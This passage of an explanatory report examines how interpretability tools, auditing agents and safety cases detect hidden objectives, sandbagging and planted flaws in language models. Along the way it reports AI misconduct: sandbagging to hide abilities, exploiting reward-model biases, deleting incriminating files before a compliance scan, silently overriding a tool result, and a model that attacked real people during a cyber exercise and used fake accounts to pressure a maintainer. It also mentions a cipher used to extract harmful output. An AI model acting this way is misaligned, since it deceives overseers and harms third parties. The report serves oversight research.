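A tool can also distract the agent from better lines of inquiry. In one configuration, agents received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program whose standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty also distracted agents, because the steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and agents followed these false leads.

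Even an agent that sees the right evidence may not work out what it means. For the model that wrote expected answers into its code, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the solutions were real. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

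These failures are partly due to the agent, and a more capable one might use the same tools better. AuditBench therefore measures how useful the tools were to Claude Haiku 4.5, not how much information they contain. That is still a fair test for a developer who plans to run audits with a similar agent.

### The natural language autoencoder audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a harder task. The target was the Claude Haiku 3.5 organism with the invented Oxford study. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the organism's odd behaviour and list as many of the behaviours as it could. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the 2025 paper that introduced the organism.

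In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and used the autoencoder to describe the activations throughout the reply. Some descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the model's turn. The agent then connected the habit to those biases. Agents with the autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing any training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without it succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

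Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected the habits. The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on general data without the Oxford documents, but the natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the organism, which had been trained on them. Some of its descriptions named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question about hidden goals, so it may have been using what the organism learned from the documents as well as the information in the activation. This would still help an auditor, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

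The autoencoder mainly helped agents explain behaviours they had already noticed. It did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. It also did not help when agents could search the documents from the model's initial training, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later training did worse than those that could not. They seemed to assume that the problem had started there and spent most of their searches in the wrong place.

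A success rate of 12% to 15% may be enough to help an auditor who can repeat the investigation. If runs are independent, ten runs have a 72% to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report. But the auditor would then need a way to recognise the right explanation among up to ten different ones.

A single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective, $r$ the chance that the audit finds an objective that exists, and $f$ the chance that it reports one that does not. The probability that the model has a hidden objective after the audit has found nothing is

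$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

With $\pi = 10\%$, $r = 15\%$ and no false reports, it falls only to 8.6%.

### Why neither study refutes the other

In AuditBench the best tools were black-box. In the autoencoder audit, the tool that made the difference without training data was white-box. The studies asked different questions about different models:

| | AuditBench | Natural language autoencoder audit |
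|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one planted behaviour | One version of Claude Haiku 3.5, with dozens of related behaviours |
| Investigator | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main task | Name the behaviour | Explain what the behaviours have in common |
| Counted as success | Any of ten guesses is right | The report shows that the model knows of its biases as a documented phenomenon |
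| Best result without training data | 58.0%, black-box | 12–15%, white-box |

The two percentages can't be compared directly, because naming one behaviour in ten guesses is much easier than finding a single explanation for dozens of them. Listing behaviours was the part of the autoencoder audit closest to AuditBench's task, and the autoencoder made no significant difference there. AuditBench did not test natural language autoencoders, so it could not have shown whether they help. Both studies tested sparse autoencoders and found that the benefit was small.

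The autoencoder study also does not quite measure whether an agent found the objective. An agent could succeed by finding a cause, the training data that described the biases, without showing that the model was pursuing high scores. The researchers had extended an earlier study's grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules sometimes gave it no credit. This change is reasonable, but it means the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

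### What a test of audits should measure

For safety, an audit should meet four criteria. An audit with white-box tools should find more than a black-box audit with similar resources. It should find flaws that nobody told the investigator to expect. It should rarely report a flaw in a model that has none. And if it finds planted flaws, it should also find flaws that nobody planted.

The gain from white-box over black-box methods is the best-measured part of this question. AuditBench makes it hard to show that interpretability meets Krishnan's requirement that it beat direct measurement, because the white-box tools did worse on average than the best black-box ones. Resources were not exactly equal, since the 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output, but this affected both kinds of tool. The autoencoder audit was more favourable to white-box methods, but it tested only one model organism.

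Success against unexpected flaws is only partly measured. AuditBench's agent knew that there was a behaviour to find, but not which one. The researchers had also refined their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours. In the autoencoder audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier work on the same model organism had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

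Shenoy and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They trained their add-on on models with known behaviours, then applied it to nine models that secretly answered harmful requests written in code. Nothing in the add-on's training resembled this. The add-on identified the willingness to help with harmful requests at least once in seven of the nine models, and in 57.8% of attempts overall, though it never mentioned the code. In tests on a smaller model, training the add-on on more kinds of behaviour improved its AuditBench results only up to a point.

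### When some of the models are clean

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted flaw, and the agent has to make ten guesses about each model. The nine or ten wrong guesses don't lower its score. An agent that always produced ten alarming guesses could therefore score well and still be useless for showing that a model has no hidden flaw.

The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in a 2025 game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The red team trained these two to perform well only when the prompt contained a "password", so their performance with the password proved that they had the ability. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made any of the five models. To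 win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each clean model was. It also had to present evidence that a referee could follow.

The red team made both kinds of model misleading. Without its password, a model called Cedar imitated the mistakes of a much weaker one. Asked to count the musical instruments on a list, Cedar answered 8, although it could reach the correct answer, 11. The clean model Yew was that weaker model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. Two other clean models had harmless but suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

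In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second it had another 80 and could also train the models. Its overall confidence that each model was sandbagging was:

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
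| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team was right about only one of the five models, Oak. It accused all three clean models of sandbagging and wrongly concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. Even the verdict on Oak rested largely on a mistake, because the team was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test where it was not. After phase two, the team was right about two of the five models, one fewer than if it had called them all clean.

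The improvement on Cedar came from training it on a single correct answer to a test question. A large jump in the score after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability. When the researchers later tried this method on every sandbagging task, it restored full performance each time. The method also improved some clean models, so it is more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the method may not suit open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer, and that outside testers often cannot train the models they examine.

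Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, and relying on them would have somewhat improved predictions. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on their warnings. This is another form of the gap between tool and agent, with people in place of the agent.

Three clean models, built to confuse one team, cannot show how often audits falsely accuse clean models in general. To be 95% confident that an audit wrongly accuses fewer than 5% of clean models, researchers would have to run it on 59 of them without a single false accusation. Shenoy and colleagues report that their add-on often attributes behaviours to models that do not have them. It described sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from the institute's two sandbagging models, but also in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

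Researchers also can't easily be sure that a model is clean. They know which flaw they planted, but not what else the original model may have learned. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have found real problems in Llama that nobody planted, which AuditBench would score as wrong guesses. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent got a harmful response from a model that had received only harmless extra training. One of the agent's requests used a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for ways to destroy property. The finding was accurate, because the harmless training had weakened the model's safeguards, but it wasn't evidence that anyone had trained the model to do harm. An audit therefore needs a rule for how serious a problem must be to count.

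### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces in the activations that have little to do with the flaw, such as signs of the training topic even when the prompt is about something else. A tool that detects these traces would do well on model organisms but might miss a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training.

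Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects the chance of finding it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the chance of finding the quirk still varied widely with the method. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% in models where the researchers had blended it into the original model's own training data. This last method is probably closest to how a natural flaw would arise.

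The tools also worked best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have. The models in this experiment had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But the figures show that the success rate on one kind of organism can be a poor guide to the rate on another, even when both have the same quirk.

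Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 organisms that earlier researchers had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. The training had damaged their ability to converse and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. After Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, a tool that reads likely next words from a middle layer improved most in the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an audit may sometimes fail because the organism is damaged, rather than because the tool is bad.

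They propose moving the trained model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the weights of the two:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}.$$

The flaw is at full strength at $q = 1$ and gone at $q = 0$. The researcher looks for a value in between that keeps the flaw but restores most of the model's normal behaviour.

The most direct test of transfer uses no planted flaws. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on real users' prompts, looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a function could return. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", though it could return numbers above "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

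They then asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, all of which had helped in earlier audits of planted flaws. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two models under study and for agents from three companies.

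Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeeded on planted flaws partly because such flaws show up as concepts that are missing from the prompt. If a prompt about recipes activates the concept of reward models, an investigator has an obvious lead. The causes they studied, however, were already in the prompt, and the tools' output almost never made explicit how a cause was connected to the behaviour. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions made the connection explicit in only 0.6% of cases.

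This is evidence against assuming that success transfers, but it does not show that the tools would miss a hidden objective that arose naturally. Such an objective would come from training rather than the prompt, so it might appear in the activations as an unexpected concept, much as a planted one does. To test this, researchers would need models that had developed hidden objectives on their own, and independent evidence of what those objectives were.

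## Can a model's dangerous features be listed completely?

An auditor who finds nothing dangerous in a model may have looked in the wrong places. A complete list of everything the model can represent would rule this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "enumerative safety" for the idea of showing that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous.

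The idea of a complete list goes back to Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition. The researchers wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they thought a full list of its features was a promising way to do so. If each neuron stood for one concept, an inspector could go through the neurons. Superposition rules this out because concepts share neurons. The researchers considered training models without superposition, though they expected such models to perform worse. They also considered working out an ordinary model's features after training, which is what sparse autoencoders attempt.

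Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, stated the aim more directly in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Machine learning usually deals in averages. A typical claim is that harm is rare over some distribution of inputs $D$, or $\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) \in H] \le \epsilon$, where $M(x)$ is the model's response to the input $x$ and $H$ is the set of harmful responses. Olah wanted claims like "a model will never lie", which cover every possible input:

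$$\forall x:\; M(x) \notin H.$$

No one can test a model on every input, but examining its features might help. If a model had only 300 features and each could be on or off, there would be $2^{300}$ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An inspector could still go through the 300 features one at a time, and if people can reason about each feature separately, this might tell them something about all the combinations. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. He also said that only "deliberate" failures might matter, and that it was very unclear how to define those.

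### From a complete list to a safe model

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The model's activations are made up of features, and the list contains all of them.
2. Every feature on the list has a correct label.
3. An inspector can tell from the labels which features are dangerous.
4. The model does something dangerous only when a dangerous feature is active.
5. The list contains no dangerous features.

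If all five hold, the model never does anything dangerous. Each of them can fail.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's proposed label. Strong activations matched well, though the researchers had picked features that were easy to interpret. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature responds to everything its label describes, which matters more for safety. If a feature labelled "deception" fires only on deceit in crime novels, the model may represent lying to a customer with another feature that nobody has found, and an inspector who relies on the label could miss it.

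One of the features fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. The researchers concluded that it represented a broad variety of errors in code. They also suspected that many other features represented other kinds of error, so an inspector who stopped at this one would probably have an incomplete list of error features.

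The premise that the list contains no dangerous features is false for any capable model. For example, a model that could not represent forgery could not warn a bank about a forged payslip. Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying, power-seeking and writing code with hidden backdoors, but they warned against reading too much into this, because a model can know about lies without telling them. The 2022 work had already anticipated the problem and suggested a subtler claim, that deception features take no part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that together carry out a computation).

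But that claim requires a list of connections as well as features. Two layers with 12 million features each have 144 trillion possible connections between them. Many of these will be by-products of superposition, because features that share neurons appear to influence one another even where the connection has no useful function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these spurious connections as a central obstacle to reasoning about a whole model instead of one example at a time.

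Harmless features can also be dangerous together. In the scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files, it had to combine an approaching compliance scan, a maintenance window and the ability to delete files. A model that helps run a company's computers needs features for all of these. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, objects to enumerative safety because the risk often lies in high-level behaviour, which an inspector can miss by looking at features one at a time. Checking every pair would not solve this, because 12 million features form about 72 trillion pairs and the file deletion needed at least three features.

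### How much the dictionaries cover

When Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, it had trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer. The larger ones contained many "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
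| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the dictionary eight times larger gave only about four times as many working features. The dictionaries covered one layer and left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. Anthropic called its set of features incomplete. For example, the model could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

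They also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and the training method explains why. If a feature is active on a share $q$ of tokens, with strength $\alpha$, leaving it out of the dictionary raises the average reconstruction error by roughly $q\alpha^2$. Omitting a feature that fires on one token in 100 million therefore adds 10,000 times less error than omitting an equally strong one that fires on one token in 10,000, so training will favour the common feature when the dictionary has limited space. For the same reason, the share of variance explained is a poor measure of coverage for safety. A dictionary could explain 99% of the variance and still lack every feature involved in planning a catastrophe, if the model hardly ever planned one.

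Nobody knows how many features there are to find. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The 30 million seems to include the dead features. Without them, the largest dictionary would cover only about 1% of a billion. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) estimates that large models have at least hundreds of millions of features, and quite likely orders of magnitude more. It also derives limits on how many features a given number of neurons can process, but these limits don't show how many features a model actually has.

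Researchers can also measure what a dictionary misses by running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the real activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, run this way with a dictionary of 16 million features, performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. They add that the errors have structure beyond random noise, so they may contain further features. What a dictionary finds also depends on the text used to train it. One trained on web pages may lack features that matter mainly when the model is acting as an assistant.

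Barez and colleagues discuss several other faults that would undermine a list. A dictionary may contain the same feature more than once, which inflates the count. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for lying might not activate on lies about money because a narrower feature activates instead, so an inspector who watched only the general feature would miss those lies. And two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain different features because their training started from different random numbers, which makes it hard to see either dictionary as the model's own list of concepts. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that even accurate reconstruction does not by itself establish that the features are the right ones or that the model uses them.

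As of late 2026, nobody has published a list of a commercial model's dangerous features that they claim is complete. Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Many researchers have also lowered their hopes for feature dictionaries. One reason, according to *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is that dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

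### If there were 50 dangerous features

A list of dangerous features has to be almost perfect item by item to have a good chance of being complete. Suppose a model has $n$ dangerous features, and the inspectors find each one independently with probability $p$. The probability that they find them all is $p^n$. For 50 features, this gives:

| Chance of finding each feature | Average number missed | Chance that the list is complete |
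|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Finding a feature also means recognising what it is. If each feature is in the dictionary with probability 0.99 and then gets the right label with probability 0.95, the chance of a complete and correctly labelled list falls to about 0.05.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because whatever hides one rare feature may hide others. With $p = 0.99$, the chance of a complete list could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two features are ever missed together, to 0.99, if the inspectors always miss all of them or none. When misses cluster, a complete list is more likely, but the average number of missed features stays the same, so an incomplete list will lack many features.

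The inspectors would also not know that the true number was 50. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and solve it by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. If two teams searched a model separately and found $n_1$ and $n_2$ dangerous features, with $m$ in common, the same method would estimate the total as

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 45 dangerous features and another finds 40, with 36 in common, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 49, which suggests that one is missing. But this works only if the features one team misses are no harder than average for the other team to find. If both teams trained their dictionaries on text in which a dangerous feature never became active, neither would find it, and the estimate would be too low.

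However, a safety argument may not require a complete list. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous plan and each would activate three separate features. If the inspectors find each feature with probability 0.90, the chance that they miss all three for a given plan is 0.001. The probability that they find at least one feature for every plan is then $0.999^{50}$, or about 0.95. The assumption that misses are independent matters even more here, since three features of the same rare plan are likely to be hard to find for the same reason.

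### Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases, one of them based on interpretability. The interpretability sketch requires only that any dangerous line of reasoning will activate at least one feature on a watch list, which is a weaker requirement than listing every dangerous feature. The imagined model is capable enough that its developers can't rule out that it could sabotage their work or hide its behaviour until release. Anthropic presented the sketches as thought experiments, not policy, and said that none of them fully succeeded.

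In the sketch, the developers train dictionaries on every layer of the model. They list human concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas and malign plans, and look for features that match. A weaker model, which has not triggered any of the tests for sabotage, labels the features. The developers also note which features become active when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave. They then examine the candidates by hand and sort them into two groups:

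| | Moderate concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Deception | Intent to carry out a harmful plan |
| Activity in harmless use | Expected at times | Almost none |
| Response to an activation | Show it to the user, and log it with permission | End the session, and investigate where privacy agreements allow |

If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times in use, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. If an investigation finds that the model attempted an extremely harmful plan, they also stop using closely related models and publish the findings.

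The rule for withdrawal requires a very low rate of false alarms. If a handful means five and people use the model for 10 million sessions a day, the model could stay in use for a full day only with at most one false alarm per 2 million sessions. The misuse probe that Google DeepMind selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, which at this scale would be 70,000 a day. Anthropic doubts that suitable features exist. A feature for intending harm would probably fire when the model wrote dialogue for Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and it might be hard to distinguish that from the model's own plans.

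To deal with missing features, the developers compare the number of training examples needed to plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour with the number of examples of something a dictionary needs to learn a feature for it. If a trigger took at least 1,000 examples and a dictionary needed 100, a dictionary trained on a random tenth of the model's training data would be trained on about 100 of the trigger examples. The developers would use a somewhat larger share to be safe. The argument assumes that natural misalignment takes at least as many examples as a deliberate trigger. Anthropic admits that the real numbers might make the method impractical.

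The sketch also includes tests on three model organisms. In each, features of concern become active every time the model misbehaves, and turning them off prevents the misbehaviour. Three successes out of three would be encouraging, but even if the three were a random sample of possible misaligned models, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Finally, in the sketch, a red team that knows the procedure tries to build models that can misbehave without being caught, and the blue team catches every one. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, a real contest of this kind, the blue team ended up right about two of five models.

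In Anthropic's hypothetical scenario, developers never use the features in training, because the model could learn to avoid activating them. This keeps the watch list useful, but the developers give up a possible way to improve the model.

### Features that almost never fire

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who led the work on Apollo Research's deception probe, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. The rule for withdrawal works only if these features almost never fire in ordinary use. But a dictionary generally learns only features that are active somewhere in its training text, and automatic labelling needs examples of the feature firing. Features that fire more rarely therefore suit the rule better but leave fewer examples for finding and labelling them.

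Anthropic's researchers counted a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that fires on average once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead. Most dead features are probably failures of training, but this test cannot distinguish them from working features that fire only in rare situations.

Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to address the problem. Developers could learn the features before safety training, when the model might misbehave more readily, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. They could also steer the model towards bad behaviour, or instruct it to behave badly, though a developer would not want a model that attempts a catastrophe on request. In each case, developers have to hope that the feature they find will also fire when the model misbehaves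 on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thought they could gather enough evidence to think this likely, but not enough to be highly confident.

Features of moderate concern are easier to find. A model may deceive harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and the same feature might become active when it assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe. Anthropic accepted in its reply that finding features of high concern was an open problem. It suggested that a combination of features might work better than any single one. For example, an alarm could sound when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for fictional characters are not. This could prevent false alarms when a model writes as Voldemort, but it could also miss a model that is planning harm while writing fiction.

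### A proved bound instead of a list

A mathematical proof could avoid the need to recognise every dangerous feature. It could use the model's weights to show, for instance, that the model gives a forbidden response to at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs from some precisely defined set, or to none of them. Because the proof must allow for the worst case in any part of the computation it does not explain, an incomplete understanding would give a weaker bound instead of a false sense of safety. Sharkey and colleagues describe a proved bound on accuracy for a single-layer transformer, on a task with exactly defined right answers. A language model has many layers, and nobody has an exact definition of deception to use in the theorem. Anthropic's sketch calls a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible".

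### How reliable interpretability could become

In 2025 Amodei wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. This did not require a complete list of dangerous features. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. His optimism came mainly from recent work on circuits and from the auditing game in which several teams found a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools.

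Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks that neither interpretability nor any other current approach was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for such reliability. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to such safeguards, reasoning that a deceptive model can easily fake its words but not its internal workings. He now thought he had not scrutinised interpretability as strictly as tests of behaviour.

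Dictionaries miss some features, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring their progress. Nanda also described a "long tail" of messy rules and half-learned habits in models, alongside the cleaner structure that researchers tend to study. He guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the cleaner structure, but could not be sure. He thought it was possible to find evidence of deception, but did not know whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before finding no such evidence meant much.

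One response to Nanda was that developers could run only the part of the model they understood and discard the rest. If they understood 99.9% of the model, the part they kept might still be useful, and the hidden deception would be gone. But nobody is close to that figure. Another participant in the discussion estimated that the best explanations accounted for 20–50% of the small parts of models they tried to explain. The GPT-4 result shows how much ability the discarded part can contain. The part developers keep may also be unsafe, because the exact strengths of the features can carry information that their labels leave out.

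Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is much easier than stopping 99.9% of catastrophes from a superintelligent system, and Anthropic could do the first without proving Nanda wrong. Nanda also made an exception for breakthroughs, including any made by AI systems that do research. Safety depends on which problems go undetected. A 90% detection rate would be a great improvement if the missed problems were a random selection, but with a model that conceals its objectives, they would tend to be the worst ones. In his essay, Amodei does not explain how a scan would rule this out.

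Nanda proposes treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Three safeguards that each caught 90% of dangerous actions would together catch 99.9% if their misses were independent, but only 90% if they all missed the same actions. A probe that is no more accurate than a monitor reading the model's written reasoning can therefore still add a lot if it fails in different cases. Researchers can measure how much their failures overlap on model organisms, though the overlap may be different for a model that is trying to evade both.

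Nanda also thought interpretability could be useful after something has gone wrong. If a model put a security flaw into important code, for example, researchers could look inside the model for explanations that nobody had thought of, then check them by other means.

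## What makes an explanation of an incident trustworthy?

When a model has already misbehaved, the investigator needs only a correct explanation of why it did so that one time. In Nanda's example of a security flaw, the developer has both the flaw and the record of how the model wrote it. Because someone has already caught the misbehaviour, the investigator doesn't need a detector with high recall, or to search the model for flaws that nobody has noticed.

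Explaining an incident is close to debugging. An investigator can replay the incident, change something and see whether the model still misbehaves, much as the engineer tested her repair of the bank's model. But people often want to know things that a repair can't reveal, such as whether the model knew it was doing harm. Suppose a model attacks a stranger's computer during a security exercise. Clearer instructions might be enough if the model mistook the computer for part of the exercise. But if it knew the computer wasn't and attacked anyway, the same disregard could show up in work unrelated to security.

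### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but evidence from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests that the word was not the cause. They ran a natural language autoencoder over the conversation, and its descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka" had appeared. The model also still replied in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

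They looked at five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply, long before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the autoencoder was not just naming languages at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that it had learned this from some training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would do better if it could infer the original language from slight traces in the prompt. The researchers later found training data that matched this guess.

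This is strong evidence, because the data exist whether or not the autoencoder's descriptions are accurate, and the researchers described the mistake before they found it. A false lead would probably not have pointed to such an unusual mistake. But a plausible cause may not be the actual one, so an engineer would also want to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stopped.

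### A correct answer from a rigged tool

Automated tests before the release of Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes ignored surprising output from a tool. In one test, the user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

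The model might have been deliberately hiding the tool's result from the user, or it might have worked out the answer itself and preferred its own. The autoencoder's descriptions supported the second explanation, because they indicated that the model had the answer 491 before it called the tool. They mentioned deception only when the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

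They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it wrote its answer, the model drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The graph confirms where the number came from, but it does not show whether the model meant to mislead the user. The conclusion that it did not rests on the descriptions not mentioning deception earlier, which is weak evidence because the autoencoder missed things in the blackmail test. The explanation can still be tested, because it predicts that the model should report whatever number the tool returns when a sum is too hard to work out without the tool.

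### Right in theme and wrong in detail

Both explanations began with a kind of description that often contains invented details, known as confabulations. To see which statements were reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary text and compare them with the text. Claims about a general theme, for example that a passage concerns the records of a Korean dynasty, were true more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage.

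Someone investigating an incident may need an explanation that gets the details right as well as the theme. "The model is considering whether its target is real" and "the model has decided that its target is real" have the same theme, but which one is true could determine whether the model knowingly did harm.

An investigator can catch simple inventions by comparing the description with the original text. The investigator can also check whether a claim recurs. When the researchers described the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that appeared at several of those tokens were more likely to be true.

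Like the test that deleted single claims, these checks cover only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking. Repetition could also mislead, because the same verbalizer describes neighbouring activations, which are similar, and may make the same mistake ten times.

Leading questions can also cause errors. If an investigator asks an activation oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it may answer yes because the question makes that answer plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted.

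### The Mythos 5 incidents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

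In its reasoning, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when the institute first disclosed the incident in August, it did not yet know at what point the model had understood that its actions were real.

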